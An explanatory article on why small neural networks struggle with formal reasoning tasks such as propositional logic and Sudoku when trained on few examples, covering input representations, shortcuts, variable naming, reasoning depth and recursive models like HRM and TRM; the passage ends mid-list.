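# Neural networks on formal reasoning tasks with little training data, and whether structured symbolic input helps

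## What a formal reasoning task is, and how the same problem can be presented

A formal reasoning task, or formal task, is a problem stated in symbols with exact rules, whose answer a computer can check. Examples include filling in a Sudoku, deciding whether one logical formula follows from another, and finding values that make a formula true. Conventional programs called solvers find the answers by exact search or deduction, using rules that a programmer wrote down. A neural network starts without such rules. It is a program with adjustable numbers, from a few thousand to many billions, which a training procedure changes step by step until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of solved examples. With only a few examples, a small network trained from scratch often fails to learn the rules. Researchers have therefore tried to replace some of the missing examples with structure,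 either by marking the parts of each problem and how they relate or by building that knowledge into the network.

We now know that neural networks can do formal reasoning. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, a large model made by Anthropic, as Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Large models like Claude learn from vast quantities of text and code, but someone with a new formal task, a small network and a few hundred solved examples still needs to know how much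 data the network needs for that task and what structure can replace data.

### One formula in five forms

The formula ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) is short enough to write out in every form relevant here. Its letters are variables, each standing for a statement that is true or false. The operators ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The formula comes from the data that Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) used in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* to train networks to find values that make a formula true.

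Let a stand for "Anna is coming to dinner", b for "Ben is coming" and c for "Carol is coming". In English the formula is then "Anna is not coming to dinner, but Ben or Carol is." A reader has to work out which phrases are the basic statements, that "but" means "and", and whether "or" allows for both Ben and Carol. In logic it normally does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives the usual rule that an "or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true. If "or" meant one but not both, the sentence would be true in fewer cases.

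The string ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) removes the doubts about wording, but a reader has to pair up the parentheses to see the grouping and know that ¬ applies to a alone. Moving the parentheses can change the meaning. For example, (¬a ∧ b) ∨ c is true when Anna and Carol both come, which the original string rules out.

Prefix notation, also known as Polish notation, does away with parentheses by putting each operator before the parts it applies to. With "&" for "and", "!" for "not" and "|" for "or", the formula becomes:

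`& ! a | b c`

To read the formula, one has to count the parts each sign takes. The sign & takes two. The first is ! followed by a, which is complete because ! takes only one part. The second is | followed by its two parts, b and c. In a longer formula, the first part of & might be twenty symbols long, and a reader would have to count through all of them to find where the second part starts. Langedijk and her co-authors gave their networks formulas in this form.

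A syntax tree shows the grouping directly, by linking each operator to the parts it applies to:

```
      ∧
     / \
    ¬   ∨
    |  / \
    a b   c
```

Every formula has such a tree because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* explains, a formula is built from single variables by applying operators repeatedly. A short program can draw the tree for any formula without error, which is not true of English sentences. But the tree doesn't specify what the operators mean, so someone who had never learned what ∧ and ∨ stand for could draw it correctly without knowing when the formula is true.

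The truth table is the fifth form. It lists every way of choosing true (1) or false (0) for the variables, with the result for each:

| a | b | c | ¬a | b ∨ c | ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

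Each row is an assignment, and the three rows that end in 1 are the satisfying assignments, which make the formula true. (The misplaced parentheses would give five, and the "not both" reading of "or" would give two.) The table leaves nothing to work out, but n variables need 2ⁿ rows, so the length grows from eight rows here to more than a million for twenty variables.

### Syntax, semantics and entailment

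The first four forms record the formula's syntax, which is how it is put together, while the truth table records its semantics, which is what makes it true or false. Two formulas can have different syntax but the same semantics. For example, (¬a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ c) is longer than the running example and has a different tree, but it has the same truth table.

In many formal tasks, the input contains only syntax, but the answer depends on semantics. Entailment is the standard example. A formula A entails a formula B when B is true in every case in which A is true. The running formula entails ¬a, since a is false in all three satisfying rows, and it also entails b ∨ c. The row in which Carol comes alone is enough to show that it does not entail b, since the formula is true there and b is false. Entailment can hold in only one direction, as it does here, since b ∨ c does not entail the running formula.

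Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, built a dataset of such questions, each a pair of formulas with the answer yes or no. They got the answers from a solver, using the fact that A entails B exactly when A ∧ ¬B has no satisfying assignment. A full truth table for their largest test problems would have had about 850,000 rows on average, more than a network could reasonably be expected to go through. They chose entailment because it depends only on the operators and the positions of the variables, so replacing a, b and c with p, q and r throughout doesn't change any answer.

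### From symbols to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so each symbol must first be converted into a list of numbers, called its embedding. These lists start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. The network can also combine the symbols' embeddings into one for a whole formula, and how it combines them determines how much information about the formula's syntax is kept.

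The crudest way is to average them. Evans and colleagues included two networks of this type as baselines, partly to check that their questions could not be answered just from which symbols appear. An average ignores order, so ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) and ¬b ∧ (a ∨ c), which contain the same symbols, get the same average, although the first rules out Anna and the second rules out Ben. The two baselines scored 51.4% and 57.1% on test questions where guessing would score 50%.

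In principle, a network that reads the symbols in order receives all the information, because the string determines the tree. But the string represents this structure only implicitly, so the network has to learn from examples that | applies to b and c. Explicit structured input, such as a tree, a graph or a list of constraints, marks the parts and their relations from the start. The network still has to learn what the operators do to truth values.

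### Training, testing and inductive bias

The examples used to adjust a network are its training set. Researchers judge the network on a separate test set, because it can memorise the training answers without learning any rule. They usually also keep a smaller validation set for choosing between versions of the network. To keep the sets of formulas separate, Evans and colleagues removed from the validation and test sets every formula that matched a training formula after renaming the variables. Otherwise, a network trained on a question about p and q might have been tested on the same question with r and s instead.

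An in-distribution test uses problems drawn in the same way as the training problems, while an out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from them in a known way, such as length. Accuracy can differ widely between the two. Langedijk and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on formulas of at most 35 symbols. It found a satisfying assignment for 94% of new formulas of the same kind, but for only 66% of those in a test set of longer formulas.

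The running formula shows how a network can fit its examples and still go wrong. Suppose a learner sees four rows of the truth table. With the values of a, b and c written in order, the result is true for 010 and 011 and false for 100 and 110. Each of the four unseen rows could be true or false, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the examples. One is the right formula, and another is ¬a, which ignores b and c and is wrong only on 000, where nobody comes to dinner.

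Which solution a learner picks, among those that fit the training data equally well, depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some of them over others. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, note that this preference can come from the design of the network, from a penalty on large weights (the adjustable numbers), or from data augmentation, which means adding changed copies of training examples whose correct answers are known. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a soft bias, in which the learner can represent very complicated solutions but leans towards simpler ones that fit the data. In the dinner example that leaning would do harm, since the simplest rule that fits is ¬a. Battaglia and colleagues add that a bias often reduces the number of examples a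 learner needs but makes it somewhat less flexible, and that a bias that does not match the task can make the results worse.

A Sudoku with one wrong digit is not solved, so the better measure is exact accuracy, the share of puzzles in which every cell is correct. This can be far lower than the share of correct cells. One network in *NeurASP* (2023) filled in 89.3% of cells correctly but only 29.1% of whole boards.

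Formulas raise a different difficulty because most have several correct answers. For the running formula, the solver that Langedijk and colleagues used gave "a false, b true", leaving c open because its value no longer matters. A network that answers "a false, b false, c true" is also correct. Their transformer reproduced the solver's answer for 56% of test formulas, but 94% of the transformer's answers were correct. The 94% is less impressive than it looks because, on average, half of all complete assignments satisfied a formula in their validation data, so blind guessing would get about 50%.

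### What counts as few examples

Training sets in experiments on formal tasks differ enormously in size. One experiment started from 10 puzzles, while Langedijk and colleagues used 800,000 formulas. These sizes are meaningful only relative to the number of possible problems. Three variables allow only 2⁸ = 256 different truth tables, so a thousand well-chosen formulas could cover them all. The 800,000 formulas have up to five variables, which allow 2³² (about 4.3 billion) truth tables. Even if no two formulas shared a table, they would cover less than 0.02% of the total. Ordinary 9×9 Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

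*What must be built in?* (2026) compares small networks trained on five versions of 4×4 Sudoku, which differ in how much of the solving procedure is provided. In two versions, 1,000 puzzles covered every input the network could meet, and it solved 100% of the grids held back for testing. In the two versions that left the network the most to learn, it solved only 10.5% and 12.9% after training on the same 1,000 puzzles, and many times more puzzles raised these scores only to 53.7% and 47.1%. Whether 1,000 puzzles are enough therefore depends on what the network has to learn from them.

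The figure of 10 puzzles comes from *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025), which reports 100% exact accuracy on new puzzles after training on 10 very hard 9×9 Sudoku puzzles and 99 altered copies of each. The network learned only which pairs of cells may not hold the same digit, and a solver then searched for the completed grid. The 81 cells form 3,240 pairs, and the rules forbid 810 of them from sharing a digit. Every completed grid gives some evidence about every pair, so 10 puzzles and their copies are a fairly generous supply of data for this task.

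## Finding out what limits a network trained on few examples

At least five causes, often several at once, can make a network do badly on a formal task, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A shortage of training examples is sometimes the cause, but one of the networks below saw more than a million examples of a simple task and still got 27.5% of new ones wrong. Another scored above 95% until researchers changed the way they generated the test problems.

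A simple first check is to compare the network's error on its training problems, on new problems of the same kind, and on problems generated another way. High error on the training problems suggests trouble with the training itself or with the number of reasoning steps. If the network solves the training problems but fails on new ones of the same kind, the examples are probably consistent with too many different rules. If it fails only on problems generated another way, it has usually learned a shortcut or tied what it learned to particular names.

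### Too many rules fit the examples

In the dinner example, knowing four of the eight rows left 16 possible rules. A truth table with five variables has 32 rows, so there are 2³² possible Boolean functions. If the training set gives the results for 16 of those rows, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions fit it. On any unseen row, half of these functions give true and half give false, so a learner with no preference among them can only guess, even if it fits the training set perfectly.

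The learner therefore needs a preference, and a standard result of learning theory, often known as the Occam bound, puts a number on the value of preferring short rules. Before looking at the data, fix a code that writes every candidate rule as a string of bits, such that no rule's string is the beginning of another's. Let K be the length of a rule's string. Suppose the learner finds a rule that gets all m training examples right, and that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the test problems. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error on new problems satisfies

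error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of all problems gets one random example right with probability 1 − ε, and all m examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The more rules there are, the more likely it is that a bad one gets every example right by luck. The bound therefore divides the permitted risk δ among the rules, giving a rule of length K the share δ × 2^(−K). These shares add up to at most δ because no rule's string is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives the formula.

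With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error bound for a 100-bit rule is (69.3 + 3.0)/1,000, or 7.2%. For a 1,000-bit rule it is (693.1 + 3.0)/1,000, or 69.6%, which is no use for yes-or-no questions, where guessing is wrong only half the time. The length of the rule accounts for nearly all of the bound. Raising the certainty from 95% to 99.9% only increases the bound for the 100-bit rule to 7.6%.

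These are upper bounds, so the true figure may be lower than 69.6%. The derivation adds up the risks of all the rules as if no two could go wrong together. K also depends on the code, so a rule that is long in one code may be short in another. A network with a million weights would have an enormous K if it were written out weight by weight, yet many such networks do well on new problems.

The dependence on the code also explains how supplied structure can help. With 20 variables, a rule written as a truth table takes 1,048,576 bits. Formulas in prefix notation use 23 different signs (20 variables and three operators), so five bits per sign are enough, and the six signs of ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) take 30 bits. The bound for 1,000 examples is then 2.4%. Giving a network the tree instead of the string similarly shortens the rule it has to learn. This helps only if the correct rule is one that the structure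 makes short.

Networks can learn more from few examples than counting alone suggests. *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks* (Tavares, Avelar and colleagues, 2020) trained small networks to recognise which assignments satisfy a given formula, aiming for 500 satisfying assignments per formula along with falsifying ones. Many of the formulas encoded graph problems, such as colouring a map-like graph with three colours. Average accuracy was close to 100%, and the networks made no errors on a benchmark that included formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The task may have been easier than it sounds, because the falsifying assignments came from setting every variable at random. This probably breaks a colouring formula in many places at once, so a network could tell the two groups apart without learning the exact formula.

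Learning a rule exactly takes many more examples if they are random. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two candidate rules disagree on a share p of inputs, every learner given fewer than 1/(2p) random examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify the correct rule, for at least one of the two. For example, the rules "the left number is greater than or equal to the right" and "the left number is greater" disagree only when the numbers are equal. With 20-bit numbers that happens about once in a million pairs, so a learner needs at least 524,288 examples to get the chance of failure below one in four for both rules. An ordinary test set would almost certainly not reveal the mistake either.

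A person who knows the rule can do far better by adding a few equal pairs on purpose. György and colleagues show that when a rule compares a weighted sum of d binary inputs with a threshold, a learner can learn the rule exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples, which is 82 for the two 20-bit numbers. They prove this for a learner that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples, and they expect the same 82 to do little for a neural network. Even so, adding cases on either side of a boundary is easy when a solver can label them.

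Training the same network on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples can show whether it is limited by too little data. If it fits the training set every time and its error on new problems keeps falling as the set grows, more data or more built-in structure should help. If several copies trained from different random starting weights agree on the training set but disagree on a new problem, the examples do not determine the answer to that problem.

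### Shortcuts that predict the answer without reasoning

A network can also do well on new problems for the wrong reason. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave very restricted logic puzzles to BERT, a transformer pre-trained on ordinary text. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice (such as "she is smart") and rules (such as "if smart and cautious, then sad"), and asks whether another adjective applies to her. Reaching the answer takes up to six steps.

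The puzzles were generated in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random, then derives which adjectives follow. The answers-first method randomly assigns which adjectives apply, then picks facts and rules consistent with them. Either method can produce any puzzle in the allowed range, and each supplied 560,000 puzzles. A network trained on the rules-first set got 95.5% of new six-step rules-first puzzles right, but only 57.3% of six-step answers-first ones. A network trained on the answers-first set got 99.0% of six-step answers-first puzzles right, but only 53.0% of two-step rules-first ones.

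Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT was big enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. The trained network instead relied partly on the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of the puzzles with 80 rules. To remove this cue, Zhang and colleagues generated about 5.6 million puzzles and kept a selection in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. The network trained on the original set dropped to 88.3% accuracy on six-step puzzles from the balanced set, which shows that it had been using the cue. Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on the six-step answers-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%.

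That is a gain, but it is far from solving the task, and other cues remained. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also predict the answer. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true. Among those that also have a certain average rule length and exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true, and balancing true and false answers in that group would require generating at least 55.6 times as many puzzles as are kept. Mixing the two methods did not help much either. A network trained on both kinds of puzzle scored 95.6% on new six-step puzzles from the mixture, but 55.2% on puzzles from a slightly changed version of the answers-first method.

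Later work found the same weakness in networks that write out their reasoning. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the BERT experiment, and accuracy fell less. Across all depths, it was 86.7% when the network was trained on rules-first puzzles and tested on answers-first ones, and 75.0% the other way round. The paper also trained a different transformer to produce proofs. That network transferred less well when its training data contained the number-of-rules cue than when the data were balanced, so it was probably still using the cue.

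*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) reports better results on a stricter test. Models had to decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. One test set paired satisfiable formulas with unsatisfiable ones that differed by a single symbol out of roughly a hundred or more, so counting features of a formula was almost no help. Models trained on written-out solution steps were nearly perfect on these pairs and on formulas from other generators, as long as the number of variables stayed within the training range.

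The first step on a new task is to try to predict the answers from simple counts, such as the length of the formula or the number of negations. If these counts predict the answers better than guessing, a network can use them too. The next step is to test the network on problems from a second generator and on pairs of problems that differ in one symbol but have opposite answers. Tests with held-out combinations of operators can reveal a related failure. More data from the same generator will not reveal a shortcut, since the shortcut works there.

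### Arbitrary names

Renaming the variables in a problem can change a network's answer even though the correct answer stays the same. Training on problems that use the variable p adjusts the embedding of p, but the network won't necessarily learn to treat q the same way unless q appears in similar problems.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, isolated this cause by training a transformer with at least 60 million weights on puzzles much like the ones about Alice. They generated fresh puzzles throughout training, so only the stock of names was limited, ranging from 150 to 9,600. Another 100 names were in the network's vocabulary but never appeared in training. The network had to write out its derivation before answering. Every version did well with familiar names, but the standard transformer failed when the question contained even one unfamiliar name.

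There are two reasons. First, the network has learned never to write a name that was not in its training data, but a derivation about that name has to mention it. The failing networks left the name out or put a familiar one in its place. Second, the embeddings of the unused names become almost identical during training. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, and the unused names receive no examples that would push them apart. Lazić and colleagues prove that one step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies the distance between the embeddings of two unused names by at most

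1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where η is the step size, λ the strength of the decay, r a limit on the size of the network's internal output and p the highest probability that the network gives to either name. A network that fits its data well gives unused names almost no probability, so r²p falls below λ and the distance shrinks at every step. The proof doesn't cover AdamW, the more elaborate training method that they used in practice, but they observed the collapse there as well, even without weight decay.

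Each remedy they tried addresses one of these reasons. A shortcut that copies names directly from the input let the network handle a single unfamiliar name, though only the version with 9,600 training names could still do this at the end of training. When all the names were unfamiliar, copying failed regardless of the number of training names, at least partly because the network could hardly tell the unfamiliar names apart. Freezing all embeddings at their random starting values fixed that, and so did resetting them every 100 steps, given enough names or the copying shortcut. Freezing and resetting suit a small network for one formal task better than a general language model, which benefits from embeddings that carry meaning.

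The effect also matters to anyone who adapts an existing model. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 spare symbols meant for later use, but these are a poor choice for a new notation, though they look neutral. In the smallest model, their embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), against 0.09 for symbols in normal use. When Lazić and colleagues trained that model further on logic puzzles, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the spare symbols as names and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters.

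Another option is to spell names out, so that a new name is a new combination of familiar letters. In *DeepLogic*, Cingillioglu and Russo (2019) had networks read small logic programs one character at a time. They trained the networks on names of one or two characters and tested them on longer ones as well. Their best network averaged 91% accuracy on the easy test set and 83% on the hard one.

Renaming the variables consistently and comparing the answers tests whether variable names limit the network. One version of the test shuffles names the network knows, and the other uses names it has never seen. If shuffling changes the answers, the network has learned associations with particular names. If only new names change the answers, the embeddings are the likely reason. Symbol-equivariant models avoid the problem by design.

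### Too few steps, or too many inputs at once

Some answers require a chain of steps, each using the result of the one before. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in a single pass. The weights that Zhang and colleagues set by hand carry out about one step per layer, which is why their 12-layer BERT handles ten steps. In Cingillioglu and Russo's comparison, a network that read the program once scored 57% on the easy test set, while one that went back over the rules several times scored 91%. Recurrent reasoning models extend this approach.

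Going over the rules repeatedly did not help on one of the 12 tasks, where every network stayed at about 50%. That task has a rule that joins two facts through a shared item: if h is related to t and t is related to j, then h is related to j.

A task can also be hard because any small part of the input carries almost no information about the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the globality degree. This is the smallest number of input positions that, together with the count of each symbol, carry non-negligible information about the answer, meaning at least 1/n^c for an input of length n and some fixed c.

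Parity is the clearest example. Suppose n people might come to dinner, and the network must predict whether an odd number of k particular guests will come. Knowing whether k − 1 of them will come doesn't help, because the last one can always change the answer. Knowing the total number of people coming doesn't help either if k is at most half of n. The globality degree is therefore k. Training adjusts weights by making small improvements, but here no small change improves the predictions until the network takes all k guests into account. Earlier proofs cited by Abbe and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about training, standard networks cannot learn parity efficiently as k grows.

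Abbe and colleagues test transformers on graphs of 2n points, joined into either one ring or two rings of n points each. The task is to determine whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 of the links look the same in both cases. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 and above after training on about 51 million graphs (100,000 steps with 512 new graphs each). Models with 25 and 85 million weights also needed steeply more training as n grew. For a variant with one ring or three, Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent with polynomial resources cannot train a transformer to do noticeably better than guessing. They conjecture that the same holds for every task whose globality degree grows with its size.

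Random graphs can hide the difficulty. After about 2,000 training steps on graphs with 24 points and 24 links, a transformer correctly answered more than 80% of questions about whether two points were connected. It had apparently learned the shortcut that points with many links are more likely to be connected.

Training the network on intermediate answers does help. For parity, the network writes down after each guest whether the count so far is odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new guest, so the globality degree drops from k to 2, and transformers learn the task easily. For the rings, the network writes out the path from one marked point, and the degree drops to 3. The format of the steps still matters. A network trained on paths of 6 links failed on paths of 12, although the graphs had the same number of points, but it succeeded when each step could use only the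 question and the latest entry.

Abbe and colleagues prove for their ring variant that room for intermediate steps is not enough without some guidance on what to write there, and they conjecture that this holds in general. However, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a transformer rewarded only for correct final answers learns to follow a chain step by step if a fixed share of the training examples are easy. The two results are compatible because the easy examples have short chains, which give the network the partial signal that long ones lack. For someone who generates their own training problems, adding easy ones is much less work than writing out solution steps.

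One test for this cause is to sort new problems by the number of steps they take, or by how many inputs jointly decide the answer, and check whether accuracy falls to chance beyond some point. The problems must come from the same generator as the training set, because a different generator can cause a drop that looks like a limit on depth. The BERT network trained on rules-first puzzles fell from 99.8% at zero steps to 57.3% at six when tested on answers-first puzzles. It still scored 95.5% at six steps on rules-first puzzles, so the number of layers was not what held it back.

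### Training that misses a solution the network could represent

Finally, suitable weights may exist, but the training procedure may fail to find them. The classic experiment is in *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2013). Each image is 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contains three small shapes, each made of five squares and randomly rotated and scaled. The task is to determine whether all three shapes are the same.

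Decision trees, ordinary networks and most of the other standard methods they tried stayed at about 50% error, no better than guessing. They then built a network in two parts. The lower part looks at each of 64 patches of the image separately and passes on 11 numbers per patch, and the upper part answers the question from these numbers. In one version they gave hints, which means that they first trained the lower part to name the shape in each patch, or to report that the patch is empty. The error rates on new images were:

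| Training images | Ordinary network | Two-part network, no hints | Two-part network, hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 49.3% | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| 40,000 | 49.9% | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 12.4% | 0.01% |

The hints made an enormous difference, but these figures alone do not show that training without them got stuck. Without hints, the two-part network made no errors on its training images at any of the three training-set sizes, and its error on new images fell as the training set grew, as one would expect if too many rules fit the examples. Better evidence that training got stuck comes from a run in which the network without hints never saw the same image twice, so it gained nothing by memorising. Its error was still 27.5% after 1,046,000 images. Another version, without a step that rescales the numbers passed between the two parts, had an error of 50.1% after 1,580,000 images.

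The most convincing evidence comes from a run that used hints only at the start. Gülçehre and Bengio trained the network with hints for a single pass over 40,000 images, after which it had 39% error on new images. They then continued training without hints, and the error reached zero by the 18th additional pass. The network could therefore represent the solution, and ordinary training could reach it from a good starting point.

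They also replaced the pixels with symbols. When the input gave the shape in each patch, a simple network learned the task perfectly within a few passes through the training data. When the input gave shape, rotation and size separately, two kinds of network still reached zero error. But when each of the 80 combinations of shape, rotation and size had its own arbitrary code, one of those two networks made no errors in training but got 22.5% of new problems wrong. The other reached zero error, but only after about 120 passes with no progress. All three inputs are symbolic and contain the answer, but with the last one the network has to learn which eight codes stand for the same shape.

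Later results weakened the claim that the task needs hints. With extensive tuning, a larger two-part network reached 6.7% error without them, and in the journal version of the paper, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) wrote only that their results "might be an indication of optimization difficulty". Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, then trained a plain network 98.5% smaller than the original, using techniques that had since become standard. It had 1% error with the 80,000 images and solved the task completely with 486,000. Much of the difficulty attributed to the task in 2013 came from the training methods of the time.

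Ramapuram and Webb then tested a harder task, in which a network must determine whether all the symbols in an image can be sorted into matching pairs. With eight symbols of four kinds, ResNet-34, a standard image network, averaged 79% accuracy after training on 100 million images. A much smaller network designed to count how often each pattern occurs reached 100%, and an ordinary network solved the task easily when given the symbol counts as input.

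Training can even destroy a correct solution. György and colleagues describe a result by Van den Broeck (2023), who showed this with a transformer that started from weights that solve a logic task exactly and was then trained in the usual way on examples of that task. In such a case, a better starting point will not be enough, because the usual training score rewards confident predictions on the training examples and can favour different weights.

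A network that makes many errors on its own training problems, or on an unlimited supply of new ones, may have this problem, but a high globality degree can cause the same errors. Hints about intermediate results help in both cases, so they don't show which cause is present. Trying newer training methods is a better way to tell. They removed most of the difficulty with the three shapes, whereas the proof about rings applies to gradient descent with any reasonable settings.

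| Cause | Test that reveals it | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many rules fit the examples | Training error is zero and error on new problems falls as the training set grows; retrained copies disagree on new problems | More examples, especially near the boundary between answers; input or network design that leaves less to learn |
| Shortcuts | Simple counts predict the answer; accuracy drops on problems from another generator or on pairs that differ in one symbol | Balance the counts; train on such pairs and on several generators |
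| Arbitrary names | Answers change when the variables get new names | Rename at random during training; freeze or reset embeddings; let the network copy names; symbol-equivariant models |
| Too few steps, or too many inputs at once | On problems like the training ones, accuracy falls to guessing beyond a certain number of steps or inputs | Train on intermediate steps; add easy problems; apply the same layers repeatedly |
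| Training misses an existing solution | Error stays high on training problems or fresh ones, but the same network succeeds after a start with hints | Newer training methods; hints about intermediate concepts; input that marks those concepts |

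## Getting more from a thousand puzzles: transformed copies and repeated computation

It is worth finding out how far the existing examples can go before changing how a task is presented. Two methods have greatly improved results on Sudoku: adding altered copies of each training puzzle, and applying the same small network many times to improve a draft answer. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined them in a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million weights, and described it as learning hard tasks from "only 1000 training samples".

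They tested HRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a new dataset of very difficult 9×9 puzzles with one solution each. The usual training set has 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 shuffled copies of each, or about a million boards. The test set has 422,786 other puzzles, and the scores below are exact accuracy. A network of HRM's size that gave its answer in a single pass solved none of the test puzzles, while HRM solved 55.0%. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported 87.4% for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only 5 million weights.

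### Improving a draft answer in rounds

HRM and TRM are both recurrent reasoning models, and TRM is the simpler one. It keeps three sets of numbers, with 512 numbers for every cell in each. The first, x, holds the question, y holds the current draft answer, and z is a working state for intermediate results. An output layer can turn y into a board of digits at any point, whereas z does not correspond to a board. Training runs this loop on each puzzle:

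```
repeat for up to 16 rounds:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z ← net(x + y + z)
        y ← net(y + z)
    read the digits from y, compare them with the solution, adjust the weights
```

Both updates use the same two-layer network. Only the first update takes the question x as input, and this difference is enough to distinguish working on the problem from revising the answer. Each round applies the two layers 21 times, so 16 rounds are as deep as a 672-layer network, but training only has to find weights for two layers. The repetition adds many reasoning steps without adding weights that could be used to memorise the training puzzles.

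The comparison with the solution at the end of every round is called deep supervision. Because y and z carry over to the next round, the network trains to improve drafts of varying quality without anyone writing out solution steps. A second output estimates whether the draft is correct. During training, a new puzzle replaces the current one as soon as this output is positive, which saves time. On test puzzles, the network runs all 16 rounds.

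To adjust the weights, training traces the error back through the calculations that produced it, which takes a lot of memory. TRM traces it through only the last of the three repetitions in each round, which contains six updates of z and one of y. The first two repetitions only improve the draft.

HRM follows the same plan but uses two four-layer networks, a fast one for details and a slow one for planning, which Wang and colleagues modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. Training passes the error back through only the last update of each network. A theorem supports this shortcut if both networks' states have settled by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that they are unlikely to have settled after only four updates. She also explained more simply why two states help, saying that the slow one holds the draft answer and the fast one holds intermediate work.

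### What each part contributes

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of TRM at a time and retrained it on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Version | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM's more expensive rule for when to stop | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for z and y | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over recent training steps | 79.9% |
| Four layers instead of two, with half as many inner updates | 79.5% |
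| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| Attention instead of fixed connections between cells | 74.7% |
| Two inner updates, repeated twice | 73.7% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Error traced through only the last two updates | 56.5% |
| HRM, for comparison | 55.0% |

Using HRM's shortcut for tracing the error did the most harm and alone brought TRM down almost to HRM's level. Adding layers also hurt, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributed to overfitting, where the larger network fits the training puzzles in ways that do not carry over to new ones. With attention, the mechanism that transformers use, the contents of the cells determine which ones the network combines. The alternative learns a fixed weight for each pair of positions. Fixed weights probably suit Sudoku because the same cells always constrain each other, but the version that used them solved none of the test problems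 in Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained TRM from three random starting points in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, and it averaged 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A simpler transformer that only repeats its layers, without deep supervision or the two-level loop, averaged 61.7%, so repetition alone accounts for much of the improvement over the single-pass network, which solved none of the puzzles.

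In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) explain the one-state result differently from Jolicoeur-Martineau, who said that the network has to store its draft and its scratch work in the same place. They found that a one-state version got more than 99% of its training puzzles right but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test puzzles. They argue that the second state helps because it changes slowly, which makes memorising harder. To test this, they built a single-state model in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slower half. It scored 3.8 points higher than their own well-tuned TRM, which had reached 88.3%.

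### Shuffled copies as supplied knowledge

None of the changes in the table removes the shuffled copies, though they may matter as much as the design of the network. Making them requires a list of changes that turn one valid puzzle into another and change its solution in the same way. For Sudoku, these are:

- renaming the digits, in 9! = 362,880 ways
- reordering the three bands of three rows, and the rows within each band, in 6 × 6³ = 6⁴ ways
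- doing the same with the columns, in another 6⁴ ways
- swapping rows with columns, which doubles the total

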